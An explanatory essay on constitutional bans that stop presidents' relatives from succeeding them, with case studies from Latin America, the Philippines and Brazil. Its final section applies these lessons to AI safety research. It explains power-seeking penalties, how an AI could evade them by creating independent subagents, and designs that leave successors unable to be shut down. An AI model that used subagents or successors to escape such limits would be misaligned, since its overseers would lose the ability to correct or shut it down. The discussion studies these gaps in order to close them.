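Ríos and Molina Barreto had complained to the IACHR about their exclusion, and in December 2021 the government settled the case. At the time, one of them was a judge of the court whose earlier ruling was in dispute. The state recognised their right to take part in politics and declared that it could not be limited "for any reason", as long as candidates met the legal requirements. According to the IACHR's *Technical Information Sheet*, the state also promised two publicity campaigns and two public forums on women's participation in politics, and the petitioners gave up any claim to compensation.

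The settlement left open whether Ríos could run, because the ban in article 186 is one of the legal requirements. A government also cannot remove a constitutional ban by signing an agreement with the person the ban excludes. But the settlement gave her lawyers an official document to cite, and the government had stopped defending the 2019 ruling.

Opponents cited article 186 again when she applied to run in 2023, according to República's *Elections 2023 some controversial nominations for President and Vice President* (2023). This time the electoral tribunal registered her. The Supreme Court let her stay in the race, as Centroamérica360's *Candidata indígena queda fuera de contienda electoral* reported, and the Constitutional Court left her on the ballot. She won less than 7 per cent of the vote.

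| Candidate and year | Outcome | Main ground | Judges on the Constitutional Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efraín Ríos Montt, 1990 | Barred | The ban is permanent, and applying it to a later election is not retroactive | In office since 1986, before his party had seats in Congress |
| Efraín Ríos Montt, 2003 | Allowed, by 4 votes to 3 | The constitution cannot apply to an earlier coup | Four of the seven appointed under his party's government |
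| Zury Ríos, 2019 | Barred | Article 186(c) covers coup leaders' relatives | In office since 2016, with a majority that often ruled against the president |
| Zury Ríos, 2023 | Allowed | The electoral tribunal accepted her, and the courts did not remove her | In office since 2021, including her former running mate |

Four cases are too few to prove that appointments decided the outcomes. Judges can disagree in good faith about retroactivity, and the settlement was new in 2023. The evidence is strongest for 2003, because the candidate predicted the exact vote from the judges' loyalties before they had heard his case.

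### The court that took office in 2026

Guatemala's current Constitutional Court took office on 14 April 2026 and will normally serve until 2031, so it will make the final rulings on who can run in the 2027 election. Impunity Watch's *La Nueva Corte de Constitucionalidad* (2026), a critical account by a human-rights organisation, describes how five bodies each chose one regular judge. Congress re-elected Molina Barreto, and the Supreme Court re-elected Dina Ochoa. The other three regular judges are new: the bar association chose Astrid Lemus, the university chose Julia Rivera and the president chose Annabella Morfín.

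Two of the five selections had serious problems. Prosecutors and police entered the bar association's polling places during its run-off vote, citing anonymous complaints, and searched the association's president. The university council met behind closed doors in a hotel outside Antigua, although the terms of 23 of its 41 members had expired. Opponents filed ten lawsuits against the council's choice, and the final appeal goes to the Constitutional Court itself.

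Congress was choosing a new electoral tribunal in the same months. Within half a year, Guatemala therefore replaced both the officials who rule first on a candidacy and the judges who rule last. A group that does well in those appointments can influence every eligibility dispute for the next five years.

### Nicaragua's clause and Rosario Murillo

When Daniel Ortega returned to the presidency of Nicaragua in January 2007, the constitution prohibited consecutive re-election and allowed nobody more than two terms. In 2009 Supreme Court judges from his party ruled that these limits did not apply to him, and in 2014 the National Assembly removed them from the constitution. In a 2018 interview reproduced by Orozco and colleagues, Ortega said he had used the same method as Óscar Arias, who returned to Costa Rica's presidency after judges struck down a ban on re-election. Ortega also argued that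 nobody may stop the people from deciding.

The 2014 amendment kept the ban on relatives. Article 147 still bars the president's relatives, within the same degrees as before, from running for president or vice-president, according to the Constitute Project's English translation of the amended constitution, *Nicaragua 1987 (rev. 2014)* (1987). The 1995 wording about people who "have been" relatives by marriage does not appear in this translation, but Murillo was still Ortega's wife, so its absence made no difference to her.

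Ortega chose his wife as his running mate in August 2016. They won that November, and she became vice-president in January 2017. This was lawful only if a wife did not count as one of the relatives in article 147. Her lawyers had some support for that reading in article 34, which protects people from having to testify against a spouse, a partner, or a relative within the same degrees. The drafters therefore named spouses separately when they wanted to include them. Torres's supporters could make the same argument in Guatemala, and it is no stronger in Nicaragua.

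The clause was therefore still in force when Murillo ran, and the electoral council either read it narrowly or ignored it. No published judgment seems to have explained the decision. Registering a candidate without giving a reason leaves the authorities free to treat the next president's spouse differently, whereas they would have to apply a stated narrow reading to both.

Ortega's party, the Sandinistas, had been able to choose both the judges and the election officials on its own. Under article 138, the National Assembly elects the Supreme Court and the electoral council with the votes of 60 per cent of its members, from candidates proposed by the president and the deputies. This threshold forces parties to compromise only if none holds 60 per cent of the seats, and the Sandinistas had won more than that in the 2011 election. The same article bars the president's relatives from both bodies,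 to the same degrees of kinship as article 147. This excluded Ortega's cousins from the electoral council, but his party could still fill it with allies.

As vice-president, Murillo was already first in line under article 149 to serve out the term if Ortega died or resigned. The 2025 amendment replaced the single presidency with a co-president and a co-presidenta, and extended the term from five years to six. Murillo became co-president that February without another election.

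A ban like article 147 could not have stopped this step, even if the amended constitution kept it, because it applies to candidates and Murillo did not have to run for office. Luis Somoza had used the same gap when his father died in 1956. A drafter can close this gap by barring relatives from *holding* the presidency or vice-presidency, whether they reach it by election, appointment, succession or an amendment that creates a new post. Ortega's party would then have had to repeal the ban before promoting his wife. It had the votes to do that, so the better wording would have made the change more conspicuous but would probably not have prevented it.

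### A ban used against a president's wife in Peru

A ruler can also use a ban on relatives to exclude a rival. Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990 and closed Congress with the army's support in April 1992. The 1993 constitution allowed him to seek a second consecutive term in April 1995. His wife, Susana Higuchi, had publicly accused members of his family of corruption and wanted her own political career.

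In 1994 a legislature with a pro-Fujimori majority passed an electoral law that barred the president's close relatives, including his wife, Susana Higuchi, from running for the presidency. Higuchi publicly attacked the law, and in August Fujimori stripped her of the title of first lady. She founded a party but was not on the 1995 presidential ballot, and Fujimori won. The electoral authorities also objected to her party's registration, so it is hard to say whether the law alone would have kept her out.

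An innocent explanation is possible. The legislature acted before the couple's final public break, and many Latin American countries have a similar rule. But Higuchi had made her accusations two years earlier, and she was the person the law would most obviously affect.

The stronger evidence that the ban served no good purpose is that Fujimori was himself a candidate. A president who is on the ballot does not need a proxy, and Higuchi was running against her husband to remove him from office. She was also unlikely to get unfair help from the government, since he controlled it and wanted her to lose.

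Drafters can prevent this misuse with a fixed exception for relatives who run against the incumbent for the same office. To apply it, officials would only need to check the list of candidates. Murillo would not have benefited, because she ran on her husband's ticket. The exception should end if the incumbent withdraws. Otherwise, a president could run against his wife and then drop out in her favour. He might still put her forward as a false opponent to divide the opposition vote, but that would do less harm than letting him use the ban to exclude a real opponent.

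How easily a legislature can pass a ban also matters. Peru's ban was an ordinary law, passed by a simple majority less than a year before the election. It would not have applied to Higuchi if new disqualifications had been barred from taking effect for elections within, for example, the next two years. Such a rule would also delay honest reforms.

### Who may challenge a candidacy

Election officials sometimes register a candidate they should have refused, so someone has to be able to object. If the law allows only political parties to do so, a government that controls the parties can prevent any challenge. In June 2016 Nicaragua's Supreme Court removed Ortega's leading opponent as head of the main opposition party, and in July the electoral council removed 28 of that party's deputies and alternates from the National Assembly. A few days later, Ortega announced that Murillo would be his running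 mate.

Allowing only parties to bring challenges can also hurt the candidate. In 1990 Guatemala's courts refused to hear Ríos Montt's personal claim, reasoning that parties nominate candidates and must defend them. The IACHR accepted this in his case because the parties had made all the same arguments on his behalf, but it recognised that such a rule could deprive someone of a defence. A candidate whose party had lost interest or come under government control would have nobody to bring the appeal.

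It would be better to let any registered voter object to a candidate and any rejected candidate appeal. Thailand's experience with petitions to dissolve parties suggests that many of the objections would be worthless. Worthless objections are easier to filter out under a ban on relatives than when the accusation is outside control, because officials can require the objector to attach the birth and marriage certificates that show the relationship. They could reject an objection that lacks these certificates within a day.

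### Deadlines before the ballots are printed

A correct ruling can still do damage if it comes too late. In 2011 the Constitutional Court ruled after registration had closed, which left Torres's party without a candidate. In 2019 Zury Ríos's case took 105 days from the registry's refusal to the final judgment, and for much of that time voters could not know whether one of the leading candidates would be on the ballot.

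Most of that delay came from too many stages. The registry and the tribunal considered her case, and the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court each considered it twice. A relative ban raises few questions of fact, so one decision by election officials and one appeal to the highest court should be enough. If each took no more than three weeks and registration closed five months before the vote, the dispute would end with more than three months to spare. A party that lost its candidate could then have ten days to name another.

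The law also has to specify what happens if judges miss the deadline, because otherwise they can decide a case by doing nothing. The simplest solution is for the election officials' decision to stand. This gives the officials a lot of power, but in kinship cases they work from certificates that the public can check.

Short appeal deadlines can also be unfair to candidates. Ríos Montt complained that Congress had cut the time for appealing against the electoral tribunal's decisions from 30 days to five in order to obstruct him, and five days is very little time to prepare a constitutional case. Legislators should set the timetable well before an election and not change it once candidates have begun to declare themselves.

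Prospective candidates could avoid much of the uncertainty if a law let them request a binding ruling a year before the vote. Guatemala's Congress did something similar when it asked the Constitutional Court about coup leaders before the 1990 campaign. Under such a law, a president's son-in-law would submit his marriage certificate and find out whether he could run. If he were barred, his party would have time to look for another candidate. The ruling should bind the court only on the facts he submitted, so that a later divorce or marriage would require a new ruling.

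### Choosing judges and keeping interested ones off the case

Guatemala's system of five appointing bodies is harder to control than Nicaragua's, where a single party with 60 per cent of one chamber could choose every judge. Guatemalan courts have sometimes ruled against powerful candidates, including the president's wife in 2011. But all the seats come up together, so an alliance needs to win three of the five bodies only once every five years. If one body appointed a judge each year instead, the alliance would have to keep winning for three years to get a majority.

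This change would not help in a country where one party controls every appointing body for a decade. It also would not stop a judge with a personal connection to the candidate from hearing the case. Ruiz Wong had served in the government of Ríos Montt's party, and Molina Barreto had shared a ticket with Zury Ríos. A fixed rule could bar judges from an eligibility case if, in the previous ten years, they had run on a ticket with the candidate, acted as the candidate's lawyer or served as a minister for the candidate's party. These are public facts, so the court would not have to assess anyone's impartiality.

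How the excluded judges are replaced then matters, as the closed draw of 2003 showed. The court should draw alternates in public, in front of both sides. If the only alternates left have connections like those of the excluded judges, a president can gain from the rule by appointing loyal alternates and finding reasons to exclude independent regular judges, which is a reason to keep the list of connections short and specific.

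None of these rules protects judges from being replaced. In 1997 Peru's Congress dismissed three judges of the Constitutional Tribunal who had ruled that Fujimori could not seek a third term. In May 2021 El Salvador's Legislative Assembly removed all five judges of the constitutional chamber on its first day in session, and four months later their replacements allowed President Nayib Bukele to run for a second consecutive term. Both constitutions had rules on removing judges, but the legislators had the president's support and enough votes to use or disregard those rules.

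### Whether the clause can be amended

Guatemala's constitution forbids amending article 186. This has protected the ban from the kind of repeal that Nicaragua's Congress passed for the elder Somoza in 1955. But politicians who cannot change the text have a stronger reason to change the judges, and the fights over the Constitutional Court since 2003 have been partly about that. Honduras's ban on presidential re-election was also unamendable, but the Supreme Court set it aside in 2015.

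Making a clause unamendable also prevents lawmakers from correcting its mistakes. Guatemala cannot lawfully add the word "spouse" to article 186, state how a late divorce affects the ban, or put an end date on the exclusion of coup leaders' families. Judges have had to settle all these questions, and each ruling makes it easier to present the next change as ordinary interpretation.

A constitution can let the legislature amend the ban without letting the people then in power benefit. It could require two votes with a general election between them, and provide that any relaxation of the ban does not apply to the current president or that president's relatives at the next two presidential elections. Legislators could still correct a badly drafted clause, but they would have much less reason to loosen it for one family, because the family would have to wait and might have lost its majority by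 then.

The rule for amending the constitution needs the same protection as the ban. In January 2025 El Salvador's legislators finished removing the requirement that amendments wait for a newly elected assembly. That July they used the shorter procedure to allow indefinite re-election, approving and ratifying the change on the same day. If the waiting period had protected the amendment procedure as well as the term limit, President Bukele's supporters would have had to win another election first or openly break the constitution.

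## Judging whether a ban has worked

Election officials can fully enforce a ban on relatives without ending the outgoing president's power. Nicaragua's ban kept both Somoza brothers out of the 1963 presidential election, but a family friend won, so the outgoing president's circle kept the government. In Guatemala in 2011, the ban kept Sandra Torres off the ballot, and the outgoing president's circle lost the government to an opposition candidate.

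A ban can succeed or fail at each of three aims: keeping barred candidates off the ballot, lowering the number of relatives in office, and reducing former officeholders' control over later governments.

Rejected candidacies are the easiest to count because registries and courts record them, but the count is hard to interpret. If officials reject no relatives for twenty years, the rule may be so clear that no relative applies, or officials may never check. Counting relatives in office is more useful to anyone worried about dynasties, but it requires family trees for hundreds of politicians and an estimate of how many relatives would have won without the ban.

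People who worry about proxy successors care most about how much control the outgoing president keeps, and the number of rejected candidates is a poor measure of that. A president whose wife can't run can still use his party, his donors and the state's resources to back a loyal minister. And if his wife would have ignored his instructions, barring her keeps a relative out of office without reducing his control.

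### What families do when no ban stops them

The closest statistical evidence comes from the Philippines, which has strict term limits but no general ban on relatives. It shows how far families can undo a term limit when relatives are allowed to run, and so how much evasion a ban on relatives would have to prevent.

Querubin (2013), in *Political Reform and Elite Persistence*, collected the names and votes of every candidate for Congress or provincial governor in the Philippines from 1946 to 2007, nearly 7,000 people. He identified relatives by their surnames. This works better there than in most countries because in 1849 a Spanish governor had officials give each town its own set of surnames, so two politicians from the same province who share a surname are usually related.

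Since 1987, members of Congress and governors have had to leave office after three consecutive terms. Querubin compared incumbents in their third term, who had to leave, with those in their second, who could run again. He estimated the limit's effect by measuring how much the gap between the two groups had changed since the years before 1972, when neither group faced a limit.

| Who holds office in the next term | Effect of the limit, members of Congress | Effect of the limit, governors |
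|---|---|---|
| The incumbent, in the same office | −56 points | −64 points |
| The incumbent, in Congress, the Senate or a governorship | −47 points | −23 points |
| The incumbent or a relative, in the same office | −25 points | −36 points |
| The incumbent or a relative, in any of those offices | −15 points | −5 points |

The term limit reduced a congressman's chance of keeping his seat by 56 percentage points but his family's chance by only 25, so relatives undid more than half of its effect. When Querubin also counted moves to other offices, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

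For governors, moving to another elected office mattered more than handing over to a relative. Many provinces contain several congressional districts, so a governor at the end of a third term can run in the one that looks easiest to win. A ban on relatives would not prevent this.

Relatives directly replaced 87 (40 per cent) of the 218 members of the Philippine Congress who were term-limited in the elections from 1998 to 2007. In the province of Camiguin, Pedro Romualdo left Congress in 1998 and became governor, while his son Jurdin took his seat. Both reached their term limits in 2007 and swapped offices. A ban on succeeding a relative would have stopped Jurdin from taking the seat in 1998 and both men from swapping offices in 2007.

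Querubin concluded that term limits had no significant effect on families' hold on power, but his data don't prove that the effect was zero. The estimate for governors is based on only 272 terms, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 43 points to a rise of about 34. Because terms lasted four years before 1972 and three years afterwards, he also tried a different comparison. It showed a fall of 34 points for congressmen's families, which is clearly different from zero, but he trusted this result less because the comparison group included first-term members.

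Two other problems make the limit look more effective than it was. Strong challengers began waiting for the incumbent to leave, so weaker politicians survived to a third term, some of whom would have lost the next election even without a limit. Querubin also had no data on mayors and vice-governors, jobs that many former congressmen took. In the long run, the limit made almost no difference to whether someone in the family returned to Congress, the Senate or a governorship. It is safe to say that relatives undid about half of the limit's effect on holding a seat in Congress, but it is less certain that families lost nothing overall.

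Some Filipinos blame the term limits themselves. *Term Limits and Political Dynasties in the Philippines* raises the possibility that the limits created the dynasties, and notes that a draft constitution in the House would have removed legislators' term limits. But removing a limit because relatives get around it would also let the incumbent hold the seat again. A ban on relatives succeeding the incumbent would keep the limit and make it harder to evade.

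### Mayors who step aside

In *Political Dynasties, Term Limits and Female Political Representation* (2020), Labonne, Parsa and Querubin studied Philippine mayors, who face the same three-term limit. Using more than 10,000 municipal elections up to 2010, they compared those in which the limit had forced the mayor out with those in which it had not, allowing for lasting differences between towns and for national trends.

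A relative of the sitting mayor won 4.7 per cent of elections when the limit did not apply, and a relative's chance of winning was about 33 percentage points higher when it did. This difference doesn't mean that the limit made families more powerful, because in the other elections the mayor could usually run again and the family had no need for another candidate.

The replacements were often women. Among mayors' relatives who ran, the share of women rose from 15 per cent before the limits took effect to 45 per cent in the races the limits opened. Nearly three-quarters of the women who won those races in 1998 were related to the outgoing mayor. A ban on relatives would have excluded those relatives, so it might have reduced the number of women mayors, at least at first, and that should count against it in any assessment.

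In the same study, some relatives served a single term and then left politics so that the former mayor could run again, which is one of the few visible signs of control. Filipinos call these relatives "benchwarmers", and female relatives were three times as likely as male relatives to be one. Benchwarmers also serve in Congress. Antonio Cuenco of Cebu City left his seat in 1998, his wife Nancy held it until 2001, and he then returned for another nine years.

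A benchwarmer's departure suggests that the family agreed on it in advance, but it doesn't show who made the decisions during her term. Looking only for departures also misses relatives who stay in office and keep taking orders. Querubin found that relatives who built their own careers were more common than benchwarmers, so even a close relative often doesn't give the seat back.

### Brazil, where a ban is in force

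Thousands of Brazilian towns elect mayors under a ban on relatives, but the ban applies in all of them, so researchers have no towns without it to use for comparison.

Rios Rivera (2012), in *Political Dynasties and the Quality of Government*, counted 2,064 candidates who tried to follow a relative directly into the mayor's office in 1996, 2000 and 2004, about 4.5 per cent of all candidates. Many of these candidacies may have been lawful, because a mayor could free a relative to run by resigning six months before the election. In 2004, about a third of all municipalities, and half of those in the Northeast, had a candidate who shared a family name with a mayor elected there since 1988.

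He then compared towns where such a candidate narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost. These towns should be alike in most other ways because a few votes decided the result. A dynastic win raised the chance that the mayor was a woman by 7.5 to 11 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on public investment, the size of the town's workforce or income growth. Rios Rivera did not measure corruption, and his results apply only to closely fought towns. All the towns were under the ban, so his comparison measures the effect of a dynastic mayor rather than that of the ban. Still, it suggests that a ban could reduce the number of relatives in office without improving public services.

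Estimates of how common dynasties are depend heavily on the definition. In *Dynastic Partisanship*, Kasahara, Hidalgo and colleagues (2024) examined the 2020 elections in sixteen states. Of the winners, 5.5 per cent had a parent who had been elected mayor of the same town since 2000, and 13.8 per cent shared a surname with an earlier mayor. In *Pais e filhos*, Ferreira (2024) traced family ties in random samples of towns and found that members of political dynasties governed 26.3 per cent of those towns after the 2016 elections. His figure is higher partly because he counted relatives who had held any elected office.

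These figures do not show whether the ban has worked. A mayor elected in 2020 whose father governed the town in 2004 belongs to a dynasty, but the ban never applied to him because other people held the office in between. If relatives seem to take over less often in Brazil than in the Philippines, the ban may not be the reason, because the two countries also differ in their parties, their term limits and the way people inherit surnames.

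### Why nobody has isolated the effect

No study appears to have isolated the effect of a ban on relatives. This is difficult partly because countries tend to adopt bans just after a family has lost power. Gabon, for example, adopted its ban a year after a coup removed the Bongo family. If no Bongo is president in 2040, the ban, the coup or both may be the reason.

People whom a ban deters leave no record. A mayor's daughter who reads the constitution and joins a law firm instead of running never appears on a candidate list or in a court file. Researchers who count only legal disputes will miss her and see mainly the families most willing to fight the ban in court.

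Control behind the scenes is the hardest thing to observe. In *When running for office runs in the family*, Dulay and Go argue that when Philippine families hold several offices at the same time, a relative in a linked office takes the place of a rival who might have opposed the incumbent. Their work suggests that researchers can partly measure this control by counting a mayor's relatives in offices that are supposed to check the mayor. The count would miss loyal friends in those offices, who would be just as useful to the mayor but would not share a surname.

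Brazil's ban covers relatives only up to the second degree, so a mayor's brother can't succeed him but his nephew can. Researchers could use this cutoff to study the ban's effect. If nephews take over unusually often and brothers almost never do, the ban is changing which relatives run. The study would need family trees, because surnames alone wouldn't show whether a successor was a brother or a nephew.

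### An illustrative calculation

In this invented example, 100 mayors have reached their term limit, and 40 of them would be succeeded by a relative if the law allowed it, a share close to the Philippine figure for Congress. Of those 40 relatives, 30 would let the former mayor keep control. The other 60 mayors would lose the town to an opponent or support someone unrelated, so a ban would not affect them.

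The country now adopts a ban with a blocking rate of 80 per cent, which stops 32 of the 40 relatives. The other eight get through because of missing certificates, hidden relationships or friendly judges. Six of those eight are proxies.

The 32 mayors whose relatives can't run look for allies to run instead. The substitution rate is the share of these mayors who get an ally elected. At a rate of 50 per cent, 16 allies take office. If half of those allies obey the former mayor, eight are proxies. Adding the six relatives gives 14 proxy successors, compared with 30 without the ban.

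| Substitution rate | A quarter of allies obey | Half of allies obey | Three-quarters of allies obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 proxies | 6 proxies | 6 proxies |
| 50% | 10 proxies | 14 proxies | 18 proxies |
| 100% | 14 proxies | 22 proxies | 30 proxies |

For the ban to make no difference, every blocked mayor would have to get an ally elected, and allies would have to be as obedient as relatives. More generally, the ban reduces the number of proxies whenever the share of blocked mayors who get an ally elected, multiplied by the share of allies who obey, is below the share of relatives who obey.

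The ban also has a drawback that the table leaves out. It excludes eight mayors who would have governed independently, a quarter of the 32 blocked relatives. With a substitution rate of 50 per cent and half of the allies obeying, the ban prevents 16 proxies. If every blocked mayor finds a winning ally and half of the allies still obey, it prevents only eight proxies, the same as the number of independent mayors it excludes.

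### Is a ban useless if allies replace relatives?

Critics who call a ban on relatives useless because incumbents can back allies instead are probably wrong to assume either that allies win as often as relatives or that they obey as readily.

In the Philippines, relatives of sitting congressmen received about 13 points more of the vote than other candidates, according to Querubin. Some of these relatives may have been stronger candidates anyway, but part of the advantage probably comes from the family name, which an ally doesn't have. In Brazil, an ally from the mayor's own party may even start at a disadvantage. Klasnja and Titiunik (2017) used close mayoral elections from 1996 to 2012 to show that winning the town hall greatly reduces a party's later vote. This is only indirect evidence about substitution, since a mayor can support an ally from another party.

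Other Brazilian evidence suggests that allies can benefit from a family's support. Kasahara and colleagues note that dominant families have sometimes endorsed an ally instead of running a relative. They also described an imaginary candidate for mayor to people in small towns in the Northeast. Some heard that he belonged to a prominent local family's group, others that he belonged to a leading party, and others neither. The family and party links affected people's stated willingness to vote for him by about the same amount. But the researchers measured how far answers moved in either direction, which ordinary differences of opinion inflate, so the experiment can't show how many votes an ally would gain.

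It is harder to establish whether allies obey less than relatives. An unrelated successor has her own career and family to look after, and no family relationship with the former president to preserve. Nicaragua's Leonardo Argüello and Enrique Bolaños both turned against the presidents they followed, but Russia's Dmitry Medvedev gave the presidency back to Vladimir Putin. A president who can't nominate his capable son may also choose his weakest minister, who might be more obedient than the son.

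It is plausible but unproven that allies are more independent than relatives, and a small difference would mean the ban prevented few proxies. If every blocked mayor in the example found a winning ally, and 65 per cent of allies obeyed compared with 75 per cent of relatives, the ban would prevent only about three proxies.

Even if allies replaced every barred relative, a ban would still be of some use to people who object to dynasties, because the family would have to give up the office. That loss may last, since holding office makes it more likely that relatives will hold office later. Querubin (2016) found this in *Family and Politics* by comparing Philippine candidates who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. He had earlier estimated that narrow winners in their first race were about four times as likely as narrow losers to have a relative in office later. For the same reason, the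 ally's family may become the next dynasty. If the aim is a fair contest, replacing relatives with allies defeats the ban, because the ally gets the same help from the state.

### What Mexico's 2027 and 2030 elections could show

Mexico will soon offer a better test. Its constitutional ban on succeeding a relative takes effect in 2030, so the elections of June 2027 will be the last large round without it. Political families are still common there three decades after the country began to democratise (Behrend 2021, *Political dynasties and democracy in contemporary Mexico*).

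Mayors will be more useful for this comparison than governors. Most municipalities elect a mayor every three years, so researchers can compare the same town in 2027 and 2030. The states that elect governors in 2027 will not normally elect another until 2033.

A simple count of the relatives who take over each year would still be misleading, because the same reform ends consecutive re-election for mayors. Previously, only the president and governors were barred from a second consecutive term, according to Mexico News Daily's *Sheinbaum marks Constitution Day with reforms to end political reelection, nepotism* (2025). A first-term mayor can run again in 2027 and doesn't need a relative as a replacement, but every mayor must leave in 2030. More families will therefore want a relative to take over in 2030, when the law will prohibit it.

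The solution is to compare only mayors who are finishing a second consecutive term. The old rules would have made them leave too, so the ban on relatives is the main change for them. If relatives succeeded 20 of every 100 such mayors in 2027 and 3 of every 100 in 2030, the drop of 17 per 100 would be a first estimate of the ban's effect.

But 2027 will be an unusual baseline. Some families may put relatives forward because it is their last chance, which would make the later fall look too large. Morena's own rule against nominating relatives starts in 2027, which would make the fall look too small. Results from 2021 and 2024 would help to show how unusual 2027 was. Researchers could also check whether more mayors' relatives run for the state legislature in 2030, which the ban allows. A rise would mean that families had changed offices instead of leaving politics.

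Finding the relatives will take more work in Mexico than in the Philippines. Mexican women keep their own surnames when they marry, so matching surnames would miss mayors' wives. Researchers would need marriage records, and unmarried partners would still be hard to find.

To estimate substitution, researchers could count how many of the new Mexican mayors elected in 2030 had worked for their predecessors. It will be harder to measure whether those predecessors still control them. In the Philippines, a successor's stepping aside after one term can suggest such control, but every Mexican mayor elected in 2030 will have to leave in 2033. Researchers could instead check whether the new mayors kept their predecessors' treasurers and police chiefs, and whether they campaigned for their predecessors' return.

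## Applying the lessons to limits on an AI system's power

A president can evade a term limit by passing the office to someone the limit does not cover. Similarly, a developer who restricts what one AI system may control achieves little if that system can build, train or instruct another without the restriction. AI safety researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2015, and have had about as much trouble defining a "successor" as legislators have had defining an "ally".

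### Penalising gains in power

One way to limit an AI system's power is to lower its score whenever an action changes how much it could achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed this for reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Designers often get the reward slightly wrong, and a factory robot may break expensive equipment before anyone corrects it. Attainable utility preservation gives the system some extra goals, which it does not have to pursue, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

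$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|$$

*s* is the current situation, *a* is the action being considered and ∅ means doing nothing. There are *n* extra goals, numbered by *i*. *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward on goal *i* if the system took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as it could, with later rewards counting slightly less. The vertical bars make every difference positive, so gains and losses both count, and Σ adds the results for all the goals.

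Suppose a company uses an AI system to buy a printer. The two extra goals are to fill the warehouse and to deliver as many parcels as possible.

| Action | Warehouse goal | Parcel goal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Order the printer from the usual budget | 9 | 6 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Take control of the company's bank account and order the printer | 18 | 13 | 8 + 7 = 15 |

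To get the final score, the designer divides the penalty by what the system could achieve by doing nothing (10 + 6 = 16), multiplies by a chosen weight, λ, and subtracts the result from the task reward. If λ is 1 and the printer is worth 1 point, ordering from the usual budget scores about 0.94 and taking over the account scores about 0.06.

Turner and colleagues penalised gains in what a system could achieve, as well as losses, because designers must still be able to correct the system, even though a more capable one could do its job better. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, a system can achieve more by avoiding it, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

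In tests in small simulated grid worlds, five randomly generated extra goals were enough to make the system avoid harmful side effects, even though none of those goals described the harm. But the simplest version of the method failed an off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. When λ was above 1, the system never finished its task.

Turner later included this work in a thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and researchers still build on it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee about how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

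### Power held by another system

Suppose the purchasing system sets up a second program that gets control of the bank account. If the purchasing system can give that program orders, its own attainable scores rise almost as if it held the account, and the penalty applies. If the second program runs independently, the purchasing system's scores may stay at 10 and 6, in which case the penalty is zero even though a program it created controls the company's money.

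Stuart Armstrong described this gap in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A subagent is a system that another system creates or directs, and the penalty counts a subagent's power only to the extent that the original system controls the subagent. In Armstrong's examples, the subagent often still has to avoid changing the outcomes that the extra goals measure. But the penalty then limits only what the system and its subagent actually do, which is a weaker restriction than limiting what the system *could* do.

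*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, notes that creating subagents can bypass a penalty on gaining ability but not a penalty on losing it. Attainable utility preservation penalises both, which makes the gap harder to exploit, but Armstrong showed that this does not always close the gap.

Adjusting λ cannot help when the penalty is zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. The 2026 method also lets designers replace the *Q* values with other measures, so they could try to include power held by subagents, but they would first have to identify the subagents. In a comment on the post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong doubted that anyone could do this in general, calling it "a very tricky unsolved problem" that might have no solution. Armstrong also pointed out that penalising the creation of a subagent is not enough if the system then avoids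 larger penalties later. Any one-off deterrent in election law has the same weakness, because a couple who value the presidency more than being legally married will accept a divorce.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) instead describes a safety mechanism that measures the combined power of a system and its subagents and shuts the system down above a set level. If the total passes that level before the first subagent is finished, the shutdown comes in time. If it passes the level afterwards, the original system stops, but the subagent may keep running because the subagent probably has no such mechanism.

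### Requiring successors to accept correction

Another approach is to require an AI system to pass on its safety properties to anything it creates. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its programmers try to correct it or shut it down. Under the paper's requirements, such a system may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

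They then showed that a promising design failed this requirement. Under "utility indifference", a system gets a compensating reward if someone presses its shutdown button, so that it expects the same total reward either way and has no reason to prevent the shutdown. But the compensation also covers any loss from a shutdown that goes badly. For example, a system writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site would have no reason to make the machines obey the shutdown button, even though this would take only a little extra work.

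Soares and colleagues could not say how much effort a system should spend on keeping its successors corrigible. A system that spends as much as possible might waste huge resources checking and rechecking them. They also argued against simply adding a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons. A system that still has a reason to build such an agent will look for something that the penalty's definition does not cover. Similarly, an incumbent barred from running again may back a substitute whom the ban does not cover.

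Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to remove an AI system's reason to prevent changes to its goals. The system can refuse a change without penalty, so it gains nothing by working to prevent one. Its reward for each action is what that action would have been worth if the system had refused the change, plus a small bonus for accepting. The system therefore chooses the same actions as before but accepts the changes.

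To cover successors, Hudson extends the option to refuse changes to include changes in any system the original creates. Hudson also adds a penalty for creating a system that is not corrigible or would not pass the requirement on, and makes it larger than anything the original could gain by doing so. The proof assumes a known list of actions that create such systems. That list has not been fully defined, but Hudson suggests that for now it could cover training a neural network on a goal that is not corrigible. The paper's experiments tested whether systems accepted shutdown and new goals, but not what kind of successors they built.

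*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) calls the same requirement "corrigible progeny" and notes that earlier techniques did not ensure it. The paper also proves that no procedure can correctly judge the safety of every system that an attacker has altered. Checking a system's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible. A workshop version (Nayebi, 2026) kept the requirement on sub-agents and successors.

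### What developers' rules say

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He reported a new note that models should not circumvent restrictions "through delegation or indirect action", and a new section requiring them to support oversight, correction and shutdown. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use judgment where their instructions run out "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

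The note on delegation works like the general anti-avoidance clause in Guatemala's Law of the Judiciary. It does not have to list every kind of successor, but somebody has to decide when delegating a task counts as circumvention.

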